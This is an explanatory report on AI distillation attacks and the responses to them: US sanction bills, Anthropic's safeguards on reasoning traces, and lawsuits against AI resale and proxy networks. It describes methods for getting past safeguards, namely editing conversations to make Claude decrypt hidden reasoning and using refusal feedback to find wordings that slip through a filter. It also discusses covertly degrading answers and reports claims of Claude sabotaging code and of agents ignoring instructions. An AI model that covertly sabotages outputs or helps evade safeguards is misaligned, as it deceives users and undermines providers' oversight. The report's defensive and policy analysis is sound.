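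A private company's terms of service would therefore help determine whom the government punishes. If Anthropic changed its terms to allow small research projects, some conduct would no longer count as an attack under the bills, while stricter terms would make more conduct count. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) supports the House bill's purpose but recommends changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research.

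A mistaken finding would bring severe penalties, and under the BLADE Act they would be nearly automatic. The press release *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) described the bill as authorising export controls and sanctions, but the bill itself requires both. Its blocking provision applies to individuals as well as companies, so a mistaken finding could bar American banks and companies from dealing with Dana, the invented engineer whose username matched some suspicious requests.

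Both bills would also create a public list of attackers. The department could not publish providers' confidential information without their permission, so readers might see a company's name with little of the evidence against it. The department would also send Congress an unclassified report, possibly with a classified annex. Just Security welcomed the reports as a consistent record that would support oversight, since the debate had relied on the accusing companies' own disclosures. But providers would take part voluntarily and could choose which cases to bring.

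As Huizenga introduced it, the House bill limits the vote on listing to attacks that happen after the department completes its first assessment. The committee's deadline is 30 days after the assessment's deadline. If officials used all the time allowed, the committee could consider only about a month of conduct, and none of the campaigns of 2025 and 2026. The separate power to freeze property does cover earlier attacks.

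IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, proposes a more important change, which is for Congress to declare that any company identified under the House bill is "deemed to have engaged in activity connected to the significant theft of trade secrets". This would help the government use a 2022 law that already provides sanctions for such theft. It would also establish by statute that a model's answers contain a trade secret, which a provider might fail to prove in court.

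Neither bill had become law by early December. Huizenga offered his text as an amendment to the House's defence bill (US House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had cleared three technology measures for the final defence package. All three concern chips and the machines that make them, and neither distillation bill is among them, although the full package had not yet been released. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), bills that do not pass lapse when this Congress ends in January, and sponsors would have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Both bills have Democratic support, so the change of majority would not necessarily end the effort.

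### Acting on intelligence alone

The best argument for sanctions without court-grade proof is that the alternative is usually to do nothing. Beijing controls the decisive documents and has little reason to release them, so a state that waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt would give near-immunity to every lab that kept its invoices in China. Intelligence may also be better evidence than any a court could hear. For example, an intercepted order from a manager would identify the organisation more reliably than any pattern in a provider's log.

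Sanctions are also partly reversible, unlike a prison sentence served. Just Security recommends starting with the Entity List, then imposing targeted sanctions on people and proxy operators, and freezing the labs' property only if they carry on. Each step would come with conditions for lifting it, which would limit the damage from an early mistake. The middle step is still risky, because it would sanction individual researchers and engineers before blocking their employers, and linking a request to one person is among the easiest parts of an attribution to get wrong. Proxy operators are a safer first target, because investigators can examine their servers, buy their services and sometimes seize their records.

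Errors are likely even if officials work carefully. If the department named 20 companies and was 90 per cent sure of each, it would on average be wrong about two. At 60 per cent, which would be enough to win a civil case, it would be wrong about eight. Agreement between agencies doesn't rule out simple mistakes either. Several agencies agreed on the September advisory, which gave impossible dates for DeepSeek's teacher models that a basic check would have caught.

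Courts can catch such mistakes when they can review the evidence. In 2021 Xiaomi challenged its place on a Pentagon list of companies linked to China's military. The judge found that the Pentagon's case rested largely on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a Chinese state award to its founder. He suspended the designation, and the Pentagon dropped it two months later. Alibaba has sued over its place on the successor list, Eastland reports. A company on the Entity List is much less likely to get a judge to examine its file.

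Sanctions could also provoke retaliation. American AI labs sell little in China, so Beijing would probably target other industries. Just Security considers restrictions on critical minerals the most serious threat, because the United States lacks meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths. These restrictions could hurt companies outside the AI industry, such as carmakers. American firms that build products on Kimi or Qwen would also have to determine whether they could keep dealing with the developer. Just Security supports sanctions but warns that they would affect payments, hosting and licences, and recommends wind-down periods to limit the disruption.

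The same article objects to compulsory sanctions because a president who must punish a company has nothing to offer in return for better behaviour. This is a good argument against the BLADE Act, though its waiver leaves some room to bargain. But DeepSeek's case shows the danger of discretion. Officials apparently had enough evidence to list the company in 2025 but held back because of relations with Beijing. If they publish the listing after a trade dispute, China will say the evidence was a pretext, and outsiders will find it hard to disagree. DeepSeek would also not have learned that stopping any distillation could keep it off the list, because its conduct was not why it had stayed off so far.

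## Blocking and degrading access without knowing who is behind it

A provider can refuse a suspicious request as soon as it arrives, whatever Washington decides about sanctions. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, Anthropic's post of 12 October 2026, says that new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest from Claude by about 90 to 99 per cent, based on early evidence. *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Anthropic put the false-positive rate, meaning how often its safeguards mistake legitimate use for an attack, below 0.1 per cent. *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, in IBTimes UK, reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours of a campaign starting. A French report, KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*,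 says the bans came that quickly only sometimes.

### Locking up the reasoning

According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, most of the new measures protect Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic considers the most valuable data for a distiller. When a program uses Claude through the API, it receives the reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block", which it can't read but sends back with each new message so that Claude can build on its earlier work. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, someone could exploit this by editing the earlier part of the conversation to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it.

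The API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a thinking block are the ones that produced it. If they have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the block and let Claude answer without it. On Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the check covers every account. On four slightly older models it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026, so accounts opened earlier are probably worth more to the merchants who supply transfer stations.

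Anthropic's developer documentation, *Preserved thinking*, describes two further limits. Each Claude model can read the reasoning of only some other models, so a distiller can't take a well-guarded model's reasoning to an older model with weaker safeguards and extract it there. On several recent models, a thinking block works only in the account that produced it or in a linked one, so after Anthropic bans an account, the distiller can't continue its saved conversations from a new account.

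### Screening requests and accounts

Anthropic also screens requests in two stages, using classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* explains the general design. A classifier that needs little compute checks all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each leads only to a closer look. If it flagged 5 per cent of legitimate requests and the second wrongly confirmed 2 per cent of those, the two together would block 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests.

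Some campaigns consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. To find these, Anthropic links accounts that use similar wording, pay in the same way or send requests in the same rhythm, KultureGeek reports. It then bans the accounts or caps their use. Since 24 September it has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, so that repeated attempts cost money. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

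### What the provider does not need to know

All of these measures depend on what an account does, so Anthropic doesn't need to find out who owns it. In the invented Corvid case, the provider had to work out whether 400 accounts belonged to Corvid, a data vendor or a reseller. If all 400 are trying to extract hidden reasoning, the provider can stop them without knowing which. It does need to link the accounts to one another, which is the easiest step in an attribution, but it can block a single request without linking any accounts. The check on edited conversations only compares two pieces of text, so the provider doesn't need to suspect anyone.

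This works for reasoning traces because Anthropic forbids everyone to extract them. Ordinary answers are harder to protect because whether their use is allowed depends on what the customer does with them, and an insurer and a rival lab could send much the same prompts. A lab that asks sensible questions, keeps only the final answers and spreads out its requests is hard for a filter to detect. A filter also can't stop a lab from buying logs of other people's conversations.

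Banning accounts quickly leaves less evidence for attributing a campaign later. Because Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, it could follow the campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's new model. It could not have done so if it had banned the accounts within two hours.

### What the 90 to 99 per cent measures

Anthropic measured a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. Interconnects estimated that the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns disclosed in February produced 150 to 400 billion tokens. A 100-fold drop from that total would leave 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, but a 10-fold drop would leave 15 to 40 billion, which is comparable to the 20 billion in the Olmo 3 training set. This comparison is rough because the estimate covers all tokens, not just reasoning tokens.

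Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. Suppose distillers took 100 billion reasoning tokens a month before the new defences, and Anthropic detected all of it. Afterwards, they take 2 billion by methods Anthropic detects and 18 billion by a new one it doesn't. Anthropic would report a fall of 98 per cent when the true fall was 80 per cent. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

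The number of bans is a poor measure of success. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts, for all kinds of violations, in the second half of 2025, and the largest campaigns it has disclosed came after that. The campaign it blamed on Alibaba's affiliates averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, so even with a ban after two hours, a distiller working at that pace would collect about 53,000 exchanges and could then start again with new accounts.

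### How many of the people blocked are innocent

The effect of a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate depends on whether it is a share of requests, conversations or users, which The Straits Times' report does not specify. If a provider has a million legitimate users who each send 50 requests a day, wrongly blocking 0.1 per cent of users a day would affect 1,000 people. Wrongly blocking 0.1 per cent of requests would block 50,000 requests a day. If those errors were spread at random, they would affect about 49,000 people in one day and nearly two-thirds of all users within 20 working days.

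The provider also needs to know what share of the requests it flags are innocent, which depends mainly on how common abuse is. The table assumes 10 million requests, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, and a filter that catches 90 per cent of abusive requests, which is an invented figure.

| Abusive share of all requests | Abusive requests flagged | Legitimate requests flagged | Innocent share of flagged requests |
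|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900,000 | 9,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 10% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 53% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 92% |

The filter is the same in every row, but the share of flagged requests that are abusive falls from almost all where abuse is common to almost none where it is rare. Anthropic saw the highest concentration of abuse among new accounts, which is a good reason to begin there, as it did with its check on edited conversations. A successful defence also makes each flag less reliable. If most distillers give up, and abuse falls from 1 request in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the innocent share of flagged requests rises from 10 to 53 per cent, although the filter blocks about as many innocent requests as before.

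Requiring several flags before a ban does not reliably protect legitimate users, because false alarms cluster. A developer whose software sends requests that resemble an extraction attempt will set off the filter every time it runs, and may reach ten flags within a few hours. If false alarms were random, a legitimate user who sends 1,000 requests would have about a one in nine million chance of ten or more.

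The tolerable error rate depends on what happens after a flag. Anthropic runs another system in which Claude assesses each conversation for harm after answering. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* gives a false-positive rate of 1 per cent for it, at least ten times higher. But that system only marks conversations for further investigation and doesn't block anything, so a mistake wastes some of a reviewer's time and intrudes on the privacy of the user, who may never hear of it.

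### What honest developers pay

Many programs edit earlier parts of a conversation for good reasons. A coding assistant that works for hours, for example, has to shorten its history, which developers call compaction. Anthropic thinks this is likely the most common reason that legitimate software will have to change. It offers its own compaction and a way to change tools mid-conversation, but both are in beta, and developers who use Claude through a cloud platform have to check whether they are available there. Developers can instead drop the thinking blocks to keep their software running, but Claude may then produce significantly more tokens, which they pay for.

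Deleting personal data has also become more awkward. Anthropic tells developers who remove such data from a stored conversation to also remove every thinking block after the data first appears. If a customer gives a home address at the start of a long session and later asks the company to delete it, Claude loses nearly all its reasoning from that session. The new limits do benefit honest users in some ways. Someone who obtains a leaked transcript can't easily use another account to read the reasoning in it, and unedited conversations are cheaper to process.

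Customers also pay for some requests that Anthropic blocks by mistake. In June, Anthropic did not charge for requests that it refused before producing any output. It now charges for some of them, where it believes the filter's error rate is below 0.1 per cent, and Clubic points out that these include legitimate requests. The charge makes sense against someone trying thousands of ways to get past the filter, but it also lets Anthropic earn a little from false alarms, which is a poor incentive. However, Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, and it loses sales when it blocks paying customers. This gives it a reason to keep the filter accurate and makes its claim of a low error rate more believable.

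### Altering the answers

Since Fable 5's launch in June, Anthropic has sent developers the label "reasoning_extraction" when it blocks a request for this reason. The label helps honest developers rewrite the request or complain, but it also helps distillers. A lab trying thousands of techniques, as one in Anthropic's September report did, can see from the refusals exactly which ones to abandon.

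The September advisory advises subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, which would take this information away. A provider could, for example, answer with a weaker model or leave steps out of a solution. The distiller would not know which of its data was bad, and training on it might make its model worse. But the agencies also alleged that the Chinese labs had built systems to check incoming answers for such countermeasures, so a large lab may notice the change long before an ordinary customer does.

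If one request in 100 is abusive, the table suggests that a tenth of the altered answers would go to innocent people. Suppose one of them is a programmer at a clinic who asks for help with a dosage calculator. If the provider blocks her request, she loses ten minutes, but if it sends her a slightly wrong formula, she may put it into use. She can't appeal, because she doesn't know the provider suspected her. Without complaints, the provider would also find it much harder to tell whether its false-positive rate was 0.1 or 5 per cent.

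Altered answers would harm more people if they passed through an intermediary. Altering the answers sent to a transfer station's accounts would affect the lab and all the station's customers, including Wei, the invented programmer in Hangzhou. If Moonshot relayed its customers' questions to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, altered answers would have reached people who had never chosen to use Claude.

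Some customers already suspect that their access is being degraded. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 several developers claimed Claude was secretly spoiling their machine-learning work, which Anthropic disputes. One developer showed that a pixel-art model built with Claude's help still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. An ordinary bug could explain the difference between these two training runs.

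The head of a dating company asked Neon a leading question: whether Claude had sabotaged his code. His records suggest that Claude's agents discarded members' skin-tone preferences against instructions. That is not good evidence of sabotage, because ignoring instructions is a familiar problem with software agents and the records don't show that Anthropic intended it. But a provider that had followed the advisory could not truthfully say that it never secretly alters answers, and its customers would have reason to wonder whether it was responsible whenever their code failed.

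In February, Anthropic said it was developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful to distillers "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Silently altering outputs would fully meet that condition only if the filter never mistook a legitimate customer for a distiller. The October measures come closer because they mostly give users notice. Even when the API drops another account's reasoning without returning an error, it lists the dropped block in its response, so a developer who knows where to look can find out.

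A provider should therefore need much stronger evidence to alter an answer than to block a request, such as several independent clues and human review. With evidence that strong, it could ban the account, but altering the answers would waste the distiller's time and money, which may be useful against a lab that can replace its accounts within hours.

### Did the labs move to OpenAI?

A distiller that can no longer get Claude's reasoning may go to another provider, which would shift part of the problem to OpenAI or Google. Less than three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. The labs used it to train Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgrade of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, launched on 17 October,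 according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. IBTimes UK reports that sources quoted in the coverage said Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the labs towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

The evidence for this claim is weak. It comes from unnamed people with "direct knowledge", and nobody has published logs, account records or training data to support it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters. If the sources worked for an American provider, they may have been describing the same kind of account clues, with the same gaps, as in earlier accusations.

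Even if both labs did train on Astra, Anthropic's restrictions may not be the reason. Astra was OpenAI's most powerful model to date, and distillers follow new models, as MiniMax did with Claude without any new restriction. Anthropic began checking new accounts for edited conversations on 31 August, only days before Astra came out, so either the check or the release could explain a rise in traffic to OpenAI in September. OpenAI was also a target well before then. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that OpenAI dated the campaign it partly attributed to Moonshot's associates to July.

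Displacement is still plausible. Zhipu's employees reportedly changed models because of Fable's cyber safeguards, though that account comes from Anthropic and concerns one lab.

The providers could test this idea with figures they already have. If Anthropic's restrictions drove the labs away, activity on the accounts OpenAI links to them should have risen after 31 August or 24 September, on OpenAI's older models as well as on Astra, and Google should have seen a similar rise. If the labs simply wanted Astra, activity should have risen only on that model, starting with its release.

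## Lawsuits and seizures against resale and proxy networks

A reseller that loses its accounts with one provider can buy new ones or switch to another company's model, but a lawsuit can reach the business itself, including its website, its servers and occasionally its owners. Microsoft tried this against Storm-2139, its name for a network that sold access to OpenAI's image models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*, Microsoft filed its complaint in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024. It accused ten people, none of whom it could yet name, of breaking hacking, copyright, trademark and racketeering laws.

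### From ten unknown people to four names

In late July 2024, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to make prohibited images. The keys had been stolen from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft did not know how the thieves got all of them. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and anyone can write software to search public code for them.

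Buyers typed a description of the picture they wanted into a program called de3u, which sent it to a relay. The relay added a stolen key and forwarded the request to Azure. The picture came back through the relay, which saved a copy on an Amazon cloud server in Virginia. When Microsoft's filter refused a description, de3u reported the refusal, which helped users learn which wordings got through. Microsoft says users made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

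As usual with stolen keys, Microsoft's log pointed to innocent customers. The relay kept its own log of prompts, so its operators were better placed than Microsoft to know who had sent them. Azure keeps prompts for at most 30 days, so by December Microsoft would have lost those from July unless somebody had saved copies.

Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia had jurisdiction over people who seemed to live abroad. The network used .org and .net web addresses, and the organisations that run both endings are in Reston, Virginia. The saved pictures were also on a computer in the state. As a fallback, Microsoft argued that the defendants had enough dealings with the United States as a whole.

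The court let Microsoft seize a website while the case was still secret, then unsealed the case on 10 January 2025. Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which brings these cases, expected the site to yield evidence about who ran the network, how they made money and what other infrastructure they used (*Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*).

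It is unclear how much evidence came from the site. In its amended complaint, Microsoft attributes the names it obtained to "investigation and discovery" without giving the source of each one. Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which a party can demand records, for example from the company that hosts a suspect's code or email.

Most of the evidence Microsoft published came from the network's reaction to being sued. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes members guessing at one another's identities on channels that Microsoft was watching. One anonymous poster wrote that a member called Fiz had leaked his real name on code-sharing sites, and another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Several suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame their colleagues, while others posted the lawyers' personal details and photographs online.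 One email described a relay with more than 3,500 users and listed the aliases of the people accused. The journalist Dan Raywood, citing CyberScoop, reported that a user of a chat server said to belong to one suspect had offered to help the investigation.

Tips like these are useful leads but poor proof, because people who fear prosecution have a reason to accuse somebody else. The LinkedIn profile is also weak evidence by itself, since anybody could have made it. It had no posts, no followers and a red flower in place of a portrait, and it listed an associate's degree dated 2006 to 2026. Microsoft would have needed records that tied the alias to the man, such as the sign-up details of the account that published the de3u code, and it may well have had them.

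On 27 February 2025, seven weeks after the case became public, Microsoft named four people it alleged were behind the aliases: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran ("Fiz"), Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom ("Drago"), Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong ("cg-dot") and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam ("Asakuri"). The complaint says only that each "appears to reside" in the place named.

The claims against the four differ. Yuen's version of the relay was built for Google's cloud and seemed to contain stolen Google keys. Microsoft's hacking claim, which concerns access to Azure, names the other three but not him.

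The amended complaint also covers people Microsoft had not named, including an Austrian and seven users of the service. Four of the users allegedly made abusive images. The other three, who appeared to live in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, had gained access unlawfully but did not seem to have made anything prohibited. The relay thus served customers with different degrees of guilt, as a transfer station's pool of accounts does.

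### What happened to the defendants

Microsoft knew the identity of one of its original ten defendants, an Illinois resident, but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. It kept the right to sue again. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reports that Microsoft withheld the names of two Americans, the Illinois defendant and a person in Florida. The company said it was preparing to refer people to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

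There is little sign that prosecutors acted on this. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations up to June 2026, describes the Storm-2139 seizure but no arrest, conviction or judgment. It does report such results for other operations. In February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of a group that sold phishing kits to two to three years in prison, 15 months after Microsoft had seized its domains. Nigerian arrests followed another seizure within three months. Microsoft would have had good reason to mention any prison sentences in the Storm-2139 case too.

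A case could easily stall in Iran, but that is less likely in Britain, because British and American police often work together on cybercrime. Prosecutors may be slow or investigating quietly, or the evidence may be good enough for a civil complaint but not meet the criminal standard. None of the four has lost a trial over these allegations, and the complaint is only one side's account.

Microsoft says it cut off the network's revenue, but gives no figures for users or sales before and after the seizure. The relay's code was public, and Yuen kept his own copy on GitHub, so seizing one website could not remove the code. In the summer of 2026, Okta's researchers found that the wider trade had survived.

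### Google's suit against Outsider Enterprise

Google's lawsuit of 12 June 2026 accused a Chinese network called Outsider Enterprise of using Gemini for fraud rather than reselling it. *Google files first joint lawsuit with FBI over Chinese AI scam network* (The Decoder, 2026) summarises the complaint. Google said the group had used Gemini to help target hundreds of thousands of Americans. The group had built 131 software kits for making fake websites that imitated Google, the US Postal Service and New York's road-toll system, among others. In two weeks in May, it sent Android users 2.5 million messages with links to 9,000 fake sites.

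According to Google's general counsel, Halimah DeLaine Prado, this was the first suit in which the company worked alongside the FBI and the phone carriers AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon. Google brought the suit, although The Decoder's headline calls it a joint lawsuit. The partnership matters because each member has different powers. Google can close Gemini accounts, carriers can stop messages, and the FBI can open a criminal investigation. Google asked for an order that would give all of them a legal basis to act together, for instance by seizing domains or freezing accounts.

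That month, a federal judge in New York granted an injunction barring the group's members from using Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams, according to Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing*. The judge found that Google had shown the enterprise "threatened the security of the internet".

Google had an easier case than a provider suing over distillation would have. Scam messages pass through carriers to victims' phones, and anyone can open a fake toll site and see that it is fake. A judge could conclude that serious harm was under way without relying on Gemini's logs or knowing who in China was responsible.

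### What an order can do when the defendants stay away

Defendants in China or Iran can ignore an American injunction, but the order still works because it also reaches companies that cannot ignore it, such as the registry that runs .com, a domain's registrar, or the company hosting a server. These companies generally will not cut off a customer because another business asks them to. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey (2023), in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, explain that hosts in the United States have for decades insisted on a court order, while hosts elsewhere have wanted a government's direction. Hogan-Burney ran Microsoft's programme of such cases and Ramsey is a litigator in the field, so they know the procedure well and have an interest in defending it.

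They describe a standard sequence. The company spends weeks or months mapping a criminal operation's domains and network addresses. It then files suit with sworn statements and asks the judge for a temporary restraining order, usually before the defendants know about the case. If the judge agrees, the company posts a bond, typically $50,000 to $250,000, to cover harm to others, and the domains stop working or pass into its control. The company then uses subpoenas to look for the defendants and notifies them at whatever email and chat addresses it has found. If they never answer, it asks for a default judgment, which ends the case without a trial.

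According to a June 2026 notice to unnamed malware operators, Microsoft asked a court to direct registries and registrars to disable or transfer the operators' domains, and to isolate and preserve the content. Preservation helps with attribution because an order to the host can freeze the customer database that the AI provider lacks.

Microsoft had used this power a month earlier against Fox Tempest, a group that sold a way of disguising malware as trusted software. internetcases' *Microsoft secures court order disrupting malware code-signing operation* reports that two of the defendants had set up more than 580 fraudulent Microsoft customer accounts, and that the scheme used shell companies and forged identity documents. Account merchants in the AI trade work similarly. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 of the group's certificates in October 2025, but this did not stop the group, and the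 court cited that failure as a reason to step in. It ordered the registrar GoDaddy and an offshore host, Cloudzy, to keep the group from controlling a domain. Microsoft was still working with the FBI and Europol, the EU's police agency, to identify the people involved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Takes Down Group Operating Ransomware-Enabling Signing Tool* (2026).

A court order can disrupt a network before anyone has identified its operators, and sometimes they are never identified. In a case over Necurs, a network of millions of infected computers, a court granted a permanent injunction in 2021 against defendants still listed as John Does, according to Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2*. The company seeking the order has to link the domains to the harm, which is much easier than linking them to a person.

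A default judgment is weak evidence of who did what, because the court generally accepts the claimant's uncontested factual allegations as true. If a newspaper accurately reported that a judge had ruled against a named reseller, readers could wrongly assume that someone had tested the evidence. A default judgment is still better evidence than a blog post, since the claimant's witnesses swear to their statements and a judge can question them.

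If Anthropic sued the operators of Poison Claude, the reseller with a server in Mumbai, a court could order Cloudflare to stop serving the address that handles customers' requests. Cloudflare, an American company, had declined to act against that address. A subpoena could also reveal who paid for the service. But the Mumbai server would keep running, and the operators could send their few hundred users a new address the same day. An American court could seize almost nothing from a transfer station with a Chinese domain and host.

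The best comparison for the supply of accounts is Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that Microsoft says created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts for sale. After a court-approved seizure, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 per cent, according to Microsoft. That is a large effect for a lawsuit that did not require the three named defendants to appear. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* was a request to end the case by default.

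### When the defendants do turn up

Defendants named in a lawsuit may appear in court and try to use the case to learn about the plaintiff's defences. In 2021 Google sued two men in Russia over Glupteba, a network of hijacked computers. They did not respond at first, and the court recorded a default. According to SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators*, they then hired lawyers and got the default set aside, arguing that Google had not properly notified them and that the court had no power over them. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* says they tried to use the proceedings to get information about the company's defences, with no intention of obeying the court. The judge agreed that they had tried to mislead her, sanctioned them and entered a default judgment against them.

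Google won, but a Chinese AI lab would be a much better-funded opponent. If Anthropic sued Moonshot for breach of contract, Moonshot could ask for the evidence linking the accounts to Moonshot's staff. A fair trial would require Anthropic to hand over much of it, perhaps under a confidentiality order that lets only the lawyers read it. That gives an accuser good reason to publish a blog post instead of suing, though outsiders have just as good a reason to want the evidence tested in court.

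### IPIDEA and NetNut

Cutting off resellers does little about the residential proxies that disguise where their traffic comes from. Google moved against two of the largest proxy networks in 2026, IPIDEA in January and NetNut on 2 July.

Google (2026) estimates that NetNut controlled at least two million devices, such as smart TVs and streaming boxes, but warns that the size of these networks is extremely hard to measure. Some devices come with the proxy software already installed, and others get it when their owners download an app that hides it. In one week in June, Google saw 316 distinct groups of attackers, including criminals and spies, using addresses it suspected of belonging to NetNut. An address from that pool is therefore very weak evidence of which group made a given request.

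| | IPIDEA, January 2026 | NetNut, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers Google saw using it in one week | More than 550 groups | 316 groups |
| What Google did | Went to court to take down domains, and removed apps containing the proxy software from protected Android devices | Closed the Google accounts that NetNut used to control devices, and disabled apps containing its software |
| Who helped | Cloudflare, which disrupted the domains, and security firms that tracked the network | The FBI, the network operator Lumen and others |
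| Effect that Google claimed | Millions fewer devices | Millions fewer devices |

Google needed a court order against IPIDEA because other companies ran the domains. It could act against NetNut without one because NetNut had been sending commands to its devices through Google's own services, so Google could close the accounts it used under its terms of service. Google also shared technical details of NetNut's software with other platforms, researchers and the police. It does not say what the FBI or Lumen contributed, although a network operator like Lumen can see traffic between infected devices and the servers that control them.

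Google's protection for Android covers only certified devices. Cheap streaming boxes sold with proxy software already installed are often uncertified, so their owners would get no warning.

The claim of "millions" fewer devices comes from Google and covers the period just after each operation. If NetNut had only slightly more than two million devices, losing millions would have nearly destroyed it. Google expected a less final outcome because, after January, it had seen operators who lost their own devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it, so a damaged network could look healthy to its customers. Google did not publish how much of IPIDEA's capacity came back this way.

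Buying from a rival does not by itself add infected devices, so the total supply could have shrunk even while each brand kept selling. If it did, prices should have risen, but Google reports no prices. NetNut also let other companies sell its network under their own names, and Google has high confidence that many popular brands were doing so. An investigator who traces a request to one proxy brand may therefore have identified only a reseller, not the company that runs the network. Google concluded that it would have to target several connected providers at once.

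### Where private action stops

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which Microsoft was suing, also prohibited the company from breaking into Storm-2139's relay and copying its log to learn who had used it. The Act exempts authorised work by police and intelligence agencies, but not a company pursuing a thief. A provider can instead act on its own systems, ask other companies to act on theirs, or go to court.

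Some lawmakers have proposed changing this to allow what is usually called "hacking back". Representatives Tom Graves and Kyrsten Sinema introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017, and Graves reintroduced it in 2019. The bill would have protected a victim of persistent intrusion from prosecution for entering the attacker's computer to identify the attacker, interrupt the attack or watch what the attacker did. The victim would have had to notify the FBI first and could not have destroyed other people's data. On a computer that only relayed the attack, the victim could have done little more than gather information. Anyone harmed could still have sued the victim. Neither version became law.

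There is a clear case for such a law in the resale trade, where an operator can erase the decisive records long before a legal request arrives. A provider's engineers could probably copy those records in an afternoon.

The objection is that the provider may be wrong about whose computer it is entering. For example, it might trace a distillation campaign to an address in Osaka and break into a family's streaming box that a proxy network had taken over. Even a correctly identified transfer station holds its other customers' prompts, including those of Wei, the invented programmer in Hangzhou, which contain his employer's code. The 2017 bill also might not have covered distillation, since it is doubtful that distillation counts as hacking.

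Even court-supervised seizures have harmed third parties. In 2014 a court let Microsoft take control of domains belonging to No-IP, a service that gives home computers a fixed web address, because criminals were using some of the addresses to run malware. Legitimate customers also lost service, and a commenter on the security site DShield complained that the order had disrupted millions of them. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey call it a brief outage caused by a technical mistake, and add that the provider "seemed to have crossed the line into complicit action" with the criminals. Yet when Microsoft settled the case that July, it accepted that No-IP's owner had not knowingly been involved, which means it had misjudged the intermediary's role.

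Asaf Lubin and João Marinotti have argued that courts should stop granting these orders. They say that judges are poorly equipped to assess a takedown when only one side appears, and that the bonds are absurdly low. They also likened Microsoft's suits to privateering, the old practice of licensing private ships to attack a country's enemies. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that going to court is the opposite of private warfare, and that waiting for a global system of internet governance would abandon today's victims. Their reply works for domains that serve only criminals, but it is weaker for a shared service like No-IP or a reseller with many innocent customers, where it is hard to tell who else depends on the target.

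In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act, which would let the president commission private parties as privateers to pursue foreign cybercriminals and seize their property. Like the distillation bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promises incentives for companies that identify and disrupt hostile networks, but it cannot change the hacking law.

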